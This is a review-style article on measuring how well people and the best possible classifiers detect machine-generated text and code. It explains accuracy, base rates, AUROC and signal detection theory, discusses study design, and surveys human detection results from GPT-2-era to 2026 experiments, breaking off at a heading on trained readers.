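# Human and Bayes-Optimal Reference Points for Detecting Machine-Generated Text and Code

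## The detection task and how people's performance is measured

Detecting machine-generated text or code means deciding whether a person or a language model produced it, using only the finished text or program. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or symbol, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Teachers face this problem with essays and programming homework, editors with submitted articles, and shoppers with product reviews. Researchers have built many classifiers (programs that sort items into classes) for this task, and they often compare a classifier's score with two reference points: the score that people reach on the same task and the score that the best conceivable classifier would reach. Both reference scores depend on choices that a percentage alone does not show.

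### Two sources, one item, one label

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) reduces the task to nearly its simplest form. Every text comes from either a human or a machine, and the detector, which can be a program or a person, must name the source from the finished text alone. Schnell contrasts this with the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, where an interrogator exchanges messages with unseen respondents and tries to tell the machine from the human. Turing's interrogator can follow up a strange answer with another question, whereas someone reading a submitted essay has only the text to judge by.

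Many real documents have more than one source. One writer asks a model to correct the grammar, another writes every sentence from a model's outline, and a third completely rewrites a machine draft. Anyone who assembles a test set has to sort such documents into two classes, human and machine. Schnell points out that a detector can then score very well even if the labelling rule has little to do with what its eventual user wants to know. Most experiments leave out the mixed cases, but even then the texts labelled human can be of uncertain origin. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, built a set of German chat messages and traced every human message back to a student's own submission, but still could not determine whether some students had used an AI tool to write theirs.

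### Counting right and wrong answers

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, took machine-written text as the positive class, and the usual measures are easiest to follow that way round. A judgement then has four possible outcomes. Calling a model-written item "model" is a true positive, and calling it "human" is a miss. Calling a human-written item "model" is a false positive (in a classroom, a false accusation), and calling it "human" is a true negative. Two rates carry all of this information. The true positive rate is the share of model-written items that the judge calls model-written, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written items that the judge calls model-written. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, mixes the two according to the base rate, which is the share of items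 that really are model-written:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

Most studies use equal or nearly equal numbers of human-written and model-written items, so someone who guesses will be right about half the time. This 50% baseline depends on the mix of items in the study. If only ten of 100 essays were model-written, a teacher who answered "human" every time would score 90%.

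The true positive rate has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how often the judge answers "model". Someone who guesses at random and answers "model" 30% of the time will correctly label about 30% of the model-written items and mislabel about 30% of the human-written ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies of people judging AI-generated content. The lowest accuracy it lists is 28%, from 20 university instructors who judged translations. The review describes this figure as the chance of correctly identifying a machine translation. If it covers only machine translations, a reluctance to answer "machine" would produce it just as well as an inability to tell machine translations from human ones.

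The probability that a flagged text is AI-generated also depends on the base rate. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-generated, it flags 95 AI-generated essays and 495 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-generated. If half of the essays are AI-generated, the share is 95% with the same detector.

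Classifiers usually produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which the answer is "model". Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting the first against the second at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random model-written item gets a higher score than a random human-written one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

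People rarely produce such fine scores. Ippolito and colleagues let people answer "definitely" or "possibly" for each source, which yields only three points on the curve. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, reported true and false positive rates and noted that the usual classifier measures, such as AUROC or the true positive rate at a fixed 1% false positive rate, are not easy to get from human annotators. Their annotators attached a confidence from 1 to 5 to each label, so a rough curve would have been possible. But performance at a 1% false positive rate could not be measured for a single annotator, because each experiment contained 30 human-written articles and the smallest possible rate above zero was therefore 3.3%.

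### Why researchers test people

A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the task. Papers give several reasons for reporting one, and the choice of whom to test should depend on the reason.

Some researchers measure how well people detect machine-generated text to show that people need a tool. In its review of earlier work, *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) cites an accuracy of 54% for readers without a tool, then remarks how little research had gone into automatic tools. If the tool is for teachers, the study should test teachers. Other researchers want to know whether a generator writes convincingly. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) place their own experiment in this tradition, where researchers judge a model by whether it can "fool" readers. A sample of ordinary readers makes sense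 for that purpose.

A human baseline can also support the claim that a classifier beats people. In *M4* (2023), a classifier trained on the same kinds of text came close to perfect accuracy and outscored all six annotators, but six people's scores are weak evidence of how good people can get. A baseline used for this claim needs to come from the people who are best at the task, after they have had a chance to prepare comparable to the classifier's.

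Finally, human scores measure how visible the cues are to readers. Ippolito and colleagues argue that readers notice contradictions and odd word choices, while classifiers pick up statistical regularities, such as a slight overuse of likely words. A text that no reader detects can therefore still be easy for a program to detect. A low human score shows that these readers did not find and use the cues, but the cues may still exist.

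For that question, the reference point is the best-possible classifier, an imaginary detector that uses the exact probability of each source producing each text. Schnell shows that even this detector makes mistakes whenever some texts could have come from either source, and no person or program can do better on average.

### Designing a human study

The studies in the Ramos review recruited anywhere from two expert poets to 600 crowd workers. Clark and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an acceptance rate above 95%. They then excluded 445 participants, 18.6% of the total across their experiments, for copied, vague or otherwise unusable explanations. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) used 19 native speakers who did research on language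 models to estimate an upper bound on human detection, so its results, like those from Clark and colleagues' crowd workers, don't measure human performance in general.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who report a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Papers on detection would benefit from reporting the same details, none of which are specific to biology.

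The human and model items should differ in authorship and as little else as possible. If the human items are news reports and the model items are short stories, a judge can sort them without knowing anything about machine writing. A difference that comes from how the dataset was assembled is called a dataset artefact. Russell and colleagues gave the model the title, subtitle, target length and publication of each human article, which produced pairs on the same topic and of similar length. Laubrock used articles from a local newspaper and matched them more closely. One model extracted the topic, key facts and number of paragraphs from each article and profiled the journalist's style from their other articles. A second model then wrote a matching piece. The human and AI chat messages in the same project differed considerably in length, so Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words and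 discarded any that were shorter.

When human and machine samples are closely matched on topic and length, the task measures only whether people can tell the source without those cues. Outside the laboratory, someone who uses a model may well write longer pieces or pick different subjects, and a teacher would be right to use those differences.

The format of the question also varies. In some studies, a judge sees one item and labels it. *M4* used this format rather than pairs on the grounds that it is more realistic. In the side-by-side format, the judge sees one human and one model item and is asked to pick the model's, or the human's. Russell and colleagues built matched pairs but showed the articles singly, in random order, to annotators who did not know about the pairing. Ippolito and colleagues showed readers the first 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage, asked for an answer,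 then doubled the length and asked again, continuing until all 192 tokens were visible. This is an efficient way to study the effect of length, but the successive answers are not independent, and a reader who answers "human" early may stick with it.

In a different format, people try to identify where a text switches from human to machine writing. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) ran this task as a game. The player sees a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The first sentence is always human-written, and a model usually takes over at some later point. The player stops at the sentence that looks like the first machine-written one, earning five points for an exact hit, one point less for each sentence of delay, and nothing for stopping too early. Random guessing gives an exact hit about 10% of the time and an average of 1.31 points per round, so these scores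 aren't directly comparable with ordinary accuracies. *RoFT* (2020), which introduced the game, also reported the average distance from the true boundary, which gives credit for near misses.

What judges are told can affect their answers. A judge who knows that exactly 25 of 50 items are model-written can fill in the last answers by counting. The *M4* groups had slightly uneven splits, such as 29 to 21, which prevents this. A stated base rate can also shift a judge's answers without changing what the judge sees in the text. Laubrock tested this on language models acting as judges and compared them with an ideal observer. Models with only their initial training shifted their answers too little, and most of those further trained as assistants shifted them too much. This doesn't show whether people overreact in the same way. Simply warning judges that an AI may be involved could also matter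 a good deal. In one small chat study in the Ramos review, with 21 participants, accuracy was 85% among those who were warned and 52% among those who were not.

Dugan and colleagues revealed the true author of every sentence after each round, so players could learn from the feedback, and their later scores don't measure the same thing as their first. Russell and colleagues gave no feedback. They paid $2 per article and required a written paragraph of explanation each time, partly to ensure that people read the texts. Incentives are also hard to design well. Dugan and colleagues gave one group of students a fixed amount of extra course credit and another group credit in proportion to points, but the second group also received a detailed guide to spotting machine text, so either the incentive or the guide could explain a difference between the groups. Some students also discovered that they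 could earn points without effort by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers had to filter out those answers.

Clark and colleagues assigned 130 people to each of six combinations of text type and model, 780 in all. Each person read five texts from a pool of 50 human and 50 generated ones, which works out at six or seven readings per text. Researchers can learn almost nothing about an individual reader from five answers, but with 780 readers they can estimate the average for the population reasonably well. Russell and colleagues had five experienced annotators read 300 articles each, which is enough to measure each annotator's performance, but five people are too few to give a good estimate of the average for the population they came from.

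### Sensitivity and bias

A judge who scores 60% accuracy may see only faint differences between human and machine-generated text, or may see them fairly well but hesitate to answer "model". Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first applied to perception, can separate these two cases when accuracy alone can't. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

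The theory assumes that each item leaves the judge with some impression of how machine-like it is. The impressions vary from item to item. Those from model-written items form one bell curve and those from human-written items another, and if the judge can see any difference, the model curve lies further towards the machine-like end. The judge says "model" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold, the criterion. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"). The distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the curves is c, a measure of response bias:

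d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell the classes apart. Because "model" is the positive answer, a negative c means the judge leans towards answering "model", and a positive c means the judge leans towards "human".

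Take three invented judges who each read 50 human-written and 50 model-written essays.

| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.10 | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Carla | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

Anna and Ben have the same accuracy and sensitivity, but Anna needs a lot of evidence before she says "model", while Ben needs very little. Carla also scores 70% but is less sensitive than either of them. She matches their accuracy only because her criterion is the best one for an even split. Anna and Ben would each score 74% with that criterion.

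The leaning greatly affects accuracy once the base rate changes. If one essay in ten is model-written, Anna's accuracy rises to 86% and Ben's falls to 54%, because Ben now wrongly accuses 45 of every 90 honest writers and Anna accuses nine. Their accuracy is the same when the classes are balanced, so an experiment that reported only that figure would miss this difference.

Such leanings are common in real data. About two thirds of the answers that Clark and colleagues collected on texts by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were "human", although the two sources were equally likely. In the experiment of Ippolito and colleagues, which also had balanced classes, crowd workers cast over 70% of their "definitely" votes for "human". With balanced classes, an accuracy of exactly 50% requires equal true and false positive rates, which means that d′ is zero wherever the criterion lies. A leaning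 can therefore lower a capable judge's accuracy towards 50%, but it cannot by itself produce a score of exactly 50%.

A bias towards one answer also cannot push anyone below chance in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. Laubrock points out that a bias towards "human" shifts the criterion equally for all texts, so a sensitivity below zero means that human texts look more machine-like to the judge than machine texts do. Stanislaw and Todorov mention two more mundane explanations, sampling error and mixed-up response buttons, which are worth ruling out first.

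The formulas assume two normal curves of equal width, which can't be checked from a set of yes/no answers alone. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* examines 11 datasets from visual detection experiments. In these, d′ calculated from yes/no answers was on average 36% higher than a measure that used response times to let the widths differ. The overstatement was larger for people with strict criteria. This may not hold for judgments of authorship, but if it does, d′ would overstate the ability of a cautious judge like Anna.

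Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of true positives and false positives and 1 to the number of items in each class. A flawless judge of 30 human and 30 model items then gets a d′ of about 4.3, while a flawless judge of five and five gets 2.8, so near the ceiling d′ mostly reflects the size of the test. Researchers must also decide how to treat "not sure" answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) allowed them but excluded them from the d′ calculation. Its d′ therefore covers only the judgements that people felt able to make, which is probably an easier test than forcing them to choose.

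### Side-by-side scores and single-item scores

In the side-by-side format, the judge compares two impressions and picks the stronger one, so the judge needs no criterion for saying "model". Under the assumptions above, the expected share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For a d′ of 1.28, this gives 82%. A person with the same d′ would score 74% on single items with a well-placed criterion and 70% with Anna's or Ben's. A score of 60% on pairs corresponds to at most 57% on single items in a balanced test.

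Someone judging a pair of texts has two pieces of evidence and knows that exactly one text is the model's, whereas a teacher judging a single essay has neither advantage. Matching the texts by subject may widen the gap beyond what the formula predicts, because the subject's effect on the judge's impression is common to both texts and cancels out.

Stanislaw and Todorov also note that the proportion of correct answers on pairs should equal the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Human scores on side-by-side comparisons are therefore best compared with a classifier's AUROC, and human judgements of single items with a classifier's accuracy, or its two error rates, at one fixed threshold. Comparing human accuracy on single items with a classifier's AUROC makes the classifier look better than it should.

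People can still be biased when they judge pairs, but the bias means something different. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports a set of Turing-test experiments in which the interrogator chose between two intervals. In these experiments, c measures a preference for one interval over the other. It does not measure readiness to suspect machines, so it is not comparable with the c of a single-item study.

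### How far a result reaches

Researchers test a sample of people on a sample of texts, but want to draw conclusions about people and texts in general. Most ask whether other people would have performed the same way, but fewer ask whether the results would hold for other texts. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts a classic warning about this problem, published by the psychologist Herbert Clark in 1973. Two experimenters test whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs. Each uses their own fixed list of words and plenty of participants, and they find statistically significant differences in opposite directions. Both are right about their own lists, but neither has learned anything about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more participants would make them more confident in their results without showing whether those results hold for other words.

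An authorship study with many readers and few texts runs the same risk, since one clumsy generated story can raise every reader's score. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, collected 1,999 side-by-side comparisons from 251 judges. People wrote both texts in each pair with an AI chatbot, and one of the two writers had seen a warning that detection software would check the result. Judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, and a test that treated every response as independent gave p = 0.0002. But the comparisons used only 41 documents by 21 writers, 12 with the warning and nine without. Two or three warned writers with a naturally chatty style could account for the whole effect, and the test cannot rule that out.

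The usual remedy is a statistical model that lets both people and items vary at random. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that conclusions can extend to items outside the study only if the model includes random effects for items. The study also needs enough items for their variation to show. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed rating experiments from a 2019 conference on language processing and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer.

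A result that is "not significantly above chance" is compatible with guessing, but it may be just as compatible with fairly good detection. Of the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed, 17 expressed doubt that people beat chance, and their accuracies ran as high as 67%. That 67% came from six athletes and coaches who judged training plans. The review uses the number of raters as the sample size when it computes intervals, so the 95% interval for this study runs from about 30% to 90%.

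By comparison, the readers in Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 test scored 49.9% over 1,950 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the confidence interval would run from roughly 48% to 52%, which would rule out any useful average ability in those readers on those texts. A few readers could still have been able to tell the difference while others got it backwards, because their scores could average out to about 50%. Most of the studies in the Ramos review published only pooled scores, so nobody can check them for this pattern.

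A researcher who wants to show that people cannot detect machine-generated text should therefore name in advance the smallest accuracy that would matter, and then collect enough answers to exclude it. If the true accuracy is 55%, a study needs about 780 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing, and more if it uses the same people and texts repeatedly.

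## Untrained readers and model-written text

An untrained reader judges authorship without practice on labelled examples and without feedback. The term describes preparation for this one task, so a professional writer can be an untrained reader too. Average accuracy has varied between experiments, with results of 47%, 59% and 66%, and chance is unlikely to explain differences that large. Summaries of the research nonetheless often say that untrained readers do no better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect that a book is machine-written, gives a typical version of this summary, citing 50–52% for personal profiles and about 55% for readers with some training.

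### The GPT-2 and GPT-3 experiments

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether people could tell the model's news articles from real ones. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had versions of the model write an article of about 200 words for each. The versions ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. About 80 people in the United States judged each version's articles, mixed with real ones, on a five-point scale with "I don't know" in the middle. The score was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses.

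Readers scored 76% against the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% against the largest, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%. They spent more time on articles by the larger models, and a comparable group scored 86% against a deliberately bad generator, so carelessness doesn't explain the low score. Accuracy also varied widely between articles. Only 12% of answers were right for the most convincing one, a report on a split in the United Methodist Church. The easiest article to identify, a muddled story about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, still fooled 39% of those who gave an answer.

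Clark and colleagues tested how well untrained readers could tell human-written stories, news and recipes from those generated by GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3. The researchers prompted both models with three human-written examples of the genre and cut every text at the end of the first sentence to pass 100 words. Readers' accuracy was 57.9% for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. It fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%, while it fell from 57% to 51% on news and from 55% to 50% on recipes.

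The GPT-3 readers were about as confident as the GPT-2 readers, and both groups marked roughly half of their answers "definitely". The researchers sorted 150 of the GPT-3 readers' explanations and found nearly twice as many comments about form (spelling, grammar, style) as about content. Different readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Some took spelling mistakes as evidence of a human, while others, including one who wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer", took them as evidence of a machine.

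Clark and colleagues then tested three short training methods on 1,170 new people. One group read advice on what to look for, another practised on three texts with the answers explained, and a third practised on three pairs of human and machine texts. The groups scored 52%, 55% and 53%. Only the 55% differed significantly from the untrained score, and the difference was not significant within any single genre.

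The published rates imply that the readers who practised on three texts caught 53% of the generated stories, up from 36% without training, while they still wrongly flagged about 40% of the human stories. If they had only become more suspicious, both rates would have risen. Three examples are very little practice, so this experiment can't show how much people could learn. Russell and colleagues found that people who often use language models for writing detected generated text almost perfectly.

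### Why readers agree and are still wrong

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied the short descriptions people write about themselves online. They collected real ones from Airbnb hosts, freelancers on Guru.com and members of the dating site OkCupid, then fine-tuned a model on each collection to write in that site's style. They used GPT-2 for Airbnb and a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 for the other two. Participants each rated 12 or 16 profiles, half of them generated, on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion of AI.

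Accuracy was between 50% and 52% in the three main experiments, which had 4,000 participants. The often-quoted total of 4,600 includes three later experiments with a different purpose. Half of the dating group could earn a $3 bonus by getting at least nine of 12 answers right, and half of the freelancer group was told after each answer whether it was correct. Neither the bonus nor the feedback improved accuracy. Participants spent a median of 14 seconds on each profile.

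Two people who read the same profile agreed on whether it was AI-generated slightly more often than they would have by guessing, so something in the profiles was influencing many readers in the same direction. To identify it, Jakesch and colleagues compared two statistical models, one predicting which profiles readers took for AI and one predicting which profiles were AI-generated.

Readers tended to suspect profiles that other people had labelled nonsensical or repetitive, and these were more likely to be generated. But readers also took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although all three were more common in human profiles. First-person wording and mentions of family made a profile seem human but had no significant relationship with its real source. The useful and misleading cues roughly cancelled out, which left accuracy near 50%.

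This explanation is convincing, but the shared cues account for only a small part of people's answers. Readers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, although Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) summarised the finding as low accuracy and high agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07. Because answers were split almost evenly between "human" and suspicion of AI, this means two readers of the same profile agreed about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model trained to predict readers' answers got only 58.1% of them right. Most of the variation in answers was therefore personal or random.

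Jakesch and colleagues also estimate that people could have reached 58.8% accuracy by relying only on the valid cues. That figure comes from a rule that flagged a profile if any of its two or three raters had called it nonsensical or repetitive, so it combines several people's judgments. Individual raters called 13.6% of AI profiles and 9.6% of human profiles nonsensical, and they called 12.7% of AI profiles and 7.1% of human profiles repetitive. A single reader applying the same rule would have scored around 55%. Using these cues better would have helped, but the short profiles gave readers little evidence.

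Misplaced confidence makes it harder for readers to stop relying on bad cues. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that readers who received no feedback made most of their errors when they felt most certain, and held wrong beliefs about the style and readability of AI text. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024) describes earlier work on faces, videos, art and poetry in which people also combined high certainty with near-chance accuracy.

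### How a score falls below 50%

If the misleading cues outweigh the useful ones, accuracy drops below 50%. In their three later experiments, Jakesch and colleagues came close to producing this effect deliberately, by using models of readers' judgements to select the generated profiles that should seem most human. Participants rated these profiles as human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real human profiles. In a balanced test of the two kinds, readers would be right about 51.7% of the human profiles and 34.3% of the generated ones, an accuracy of 43%. The researchers only selected from what the generator had already produced, so accuracy could fall this far without the generator writing any better.

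The best-known below-chance result comes from poetry. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) compared five real poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, with the first five imitations of each poet that ChatGPT-3.5 produced. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each judged the ten poems attributed to one poet, and Dibia reports that their accuracy was 46.6%. With more than 16,000 judgements, luck in the choice of readers can't explain the shortfall, but the result rests on only 100 poems.

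The title of that paper is wrong about the poems. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) shows that a simple rule separates ChatGPT's poems from the human-written ones well. The rule assigns a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It is right for about 88% of the poems from each source. Davis wrote the rule after looking at the poems, which inflates its accuracy, but it also correctly left 85% of the 702 poems in a printed anthology unflagged.

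The difference between the human and machine poems was plain, but readers interpreted it backwards. Most knew little about poetry; 90.4% read it a few times a year or less, and 66.8% did not know their assigned poet at all. They wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than the machine ones. A reader who expects machines to write nonsense and poets to write clearly will attribute a difficult poem by T. S. Eliot to the machine. Davis expects readers to score very high after seeing five labelled examples of each kind, which seems likely, but this study did not test it.

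Readers can also misjudge whether they are dealing with an AI when they have no text to judge. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), 647 people tried to tell an AI's decisions in economic games from human ones. They scored below 50% in the coordination game, which rewards players for making the same choice as their partner. They reached 56% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the AI always cooperated and people sometimes did not. When raters also saw a written justification for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game.

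Brown and colleagues note that many of their participants scored below 50%. Ordinary sampling error is enough to explain this, since the group average was 52% and each person judged about two dozen articles. The paper suggests that such scores could occur if a model's articles were more impressive than human ones, but the scores don't require that explanation.

### Experiments from 2026

In *TURING*, the broadest recent test, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge 500 texts from ten genres, half written by humans and half generated by several language models. After quality checks, they kept 7,943 of 9,164 judgements, or about 16 per text. Participants showed a modest but clear ability to tell the two apart, with around 59% accuracy and a slight tendency to answer "human". Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same collection.

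If those judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 58% to 60%. Repeated judgements by the same people and of the same texts widen it, but 500 texts still give a much more reliable estimate than the 25 headlines in the GPT-3 test. For a reader with no bias toward either answer, 59% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46, and 88% to about 2.35. A reader with 59% accuracy would be of little practical use where machine text is rare. If one essay in ten is model-written, only about 14% of the essays this reader flags will be model-written.

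Kalashnikova and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the genre and the model. Structured, factual formats were easier to judge than more complex genres. People improved by only 0.1–0.2% as they went along. They could also tick reasons for their answers, and tended to choose "AI" for texts they found monotonous or poorly connected. Giving reasons had very little effect on accuracy.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes without qualification that they cannot, but on much weaker evidence. It reports 2,318 judgements of news fragments by 1,054 people. The fragments included output from six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. Participants rated the fragments on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average rating of human text did not differ significantly from that of machine text (p = 0.38).

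However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements followed the same split, only about 46 concerned human text. Loth and colleagues report a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the two averages, but their test statistic would imply that value only if the two groups were equal in size. With 46 judgements in one group, the difference is about 0.13, and the 95% interval extends to about 0.4. If the true difference were 0.4, people would score about 58% in a balanced test, so the data do not rule out an ability close to the one in *TURING*.

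The same imbalance affects Loth and colleagues' other findings. They treat the middle of the slider as chance and note that all six models' average ratings were near it. Those averages don't show whether readers could detect machine-written text unless we also know how they rated the human texts. They also found that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). But nearly all the texts were machine-written, so anyone who habitually suspected a machine would look accurate. The published counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people making at least five judgements each would have produced more than 5,000 judgements.

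Two experiments with short stories also gave averages near chance. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found that readers preferred AI-generated stories, especially when they believed a person had written them, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). More than 2,500 participants did no better than guessing, according to Renascence's *Readers rate AI-generated short stories higher than human ones*. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three Italian stories, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a person. The average result was inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators separated the stories correctly, and nearly as many mistook the AI stories for human and the human story for AI. Both groups may have noticed the same difference but interpreted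 it differently.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), by contrast, participants recognised GPT-3.5's moral judgements more often than chance, even after the researchers had edited the texts to sound more human. Participants relied partly on first-person wording, which did not indicate whether a person or a model had written the online profiles.

### Are untrained readers at chance?

The two broad reviews of the evidence do not settle how well untrained readers detect model-written text. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 15 accuracy results for text and got 52.0%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 66%. That interval includes both chance and every average in the table below. Their separate analysis of odds ratios gave an accuracy of 40% for text.

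The studies were too different to combine, so Ramos counted results instead. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, two had a 95% interval entirely above 50%. One came from a study by Szabó and colleagues, in which 576 readers correctly identified the source of Hungarian narratives 66% of the time. The other came from the small chat study where participants knew their partner might be an AI.

This count makes people look worse than they were. Fiedler and Döpke (2025), for example, tested 63 university lecturers on academic writing. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, an average of just over 60%, which is slightly better than in *TURING*. But the review's interval, based on 63 raters, runs from roughly 48% to 72%, which includes 50%, so the study doesn't count as evidence of ability. The review also contains real null results, such as the 49.9% accuracy Šindlerová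 and colleagues found when 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of 17-year-old students.

| Study | Generator | Texts | Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-3, largest version | News, about 200 words | About 80 | 52% |
| Clark and colleagues | GPT-2 | Stories, news, recipes, just over 100 words | 390 | 57.9% |
| Clark and colleagues | GPT-3 | Same genres and length | 390 | 49.9% |
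| Jakesch and colleagues | GPT-2 and GPT-3, trained on each site's profiles | Online profiles | 4,000 | 50–52% |
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT-3.5 | Poems in the style of ten poets | 1,634 | 46.6% |
| Szabó and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Hungarian narratives | 576 | 66% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | Several models | Ten genres | 214 | About 59% |

People perform at chance in several rows but not in others. The scores come from different combinations of readers and texts, so 50% and 59% can both be correct, even within one experiment. For example, if readers scored 50% on five genres and 68% on another five, their overall score would be 59%.

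The effect of the generator is the easiest to isolate. Brown and colleagues kept the headlines and the question the same while changing the size of the model, and Clark and colleagues compared two models on the same genres. In both studies, readers were less accurate against the more capable model. Across studies, however, accuracy does not always fall with newer models. Readers judging Hungarian narratives were far more accurate against GPT-3.5 than readers judging English news were against the earlier GPT-3. Language, genre and readers also differed between these studies, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to any one factor.

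How researchers instructed the model probably matters as well. GPT-3 continued from three real examples in the first two experiments, and Jakesch and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of real profiles. Both methods make the output more like the human texts in the test. Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT for a short poem in a poet's style, and it mostly produced the same few rhyme schemes. None of these experiments compared different instructions for the same model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

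Genre clearly matters in *TURING*, which covered all ten genres in a single project. Clark and colleagues found no reliable difference between genres for GPT-3. However, they tested only three genres, with about 650 judgements for each, so they could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

The evidence on whether readers judge longer texts more accurately is mixed. Brown and colleagues repeated their test with articles of about 500 words and again found 52% accuracy, with an interval from 48% to 57%. They had also switched from newser.com to 12 world news articles from Reuters, so the texts differed in source as well as length. Jakesch and colleagues used longer profiles for the dating and freelancer sites than for Airbnb, but they also changed the model. Ippolito and colleagues showed readers more and more of the same passage and found that accuracy rose with length.

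The scoring method can change a result a little or a lot. Brown and colleagues excluded "I don't know" answers, which made up 7.8% of responses for the largest model. Counting half of them as correct would lower the score by only about 0.2 points. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (2025), raters could also label a text a mixture of human and AI writing, and overall accuracy was 19%. Of the 60 texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, raters identified eight correctly (13%) and called 29 mixtures. Excluding those 29 raises accuracy to 26%, which is still well below half but is based on only 31 answers.

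The difference between readers in 2020 and readers in 2026 is the hardest to isolate. Most people in the early experiments had probably never knowingly read text from a language model. Readers today have seen a great deal of it, which could help them even without formal practice. But the models have also changed, so comparing *TURING* with the GPT-3 studies cannot separate the effect of readers' experience from the effect of newer models. Researchers could separate them by giving the original 2020 articles to untrained readers today. If they scored well above 52%, the improvement would have to come from a change in readers.

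## Readers with experience or training

Some people detect model-written text far more reliably than the untrained readers in these experiments. The clearest evidence comes from Russell and colleagues, who hired nine freelancers on Upwork and had five of them judge 300 non-fiction articles. Each of the five batches of 60 had equal numbers of articles from American publications and model-written counterparts. They averaged about 730 words, several times the length of most texts in the experiments with untrained readers.

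### Nine readers, 300 articles

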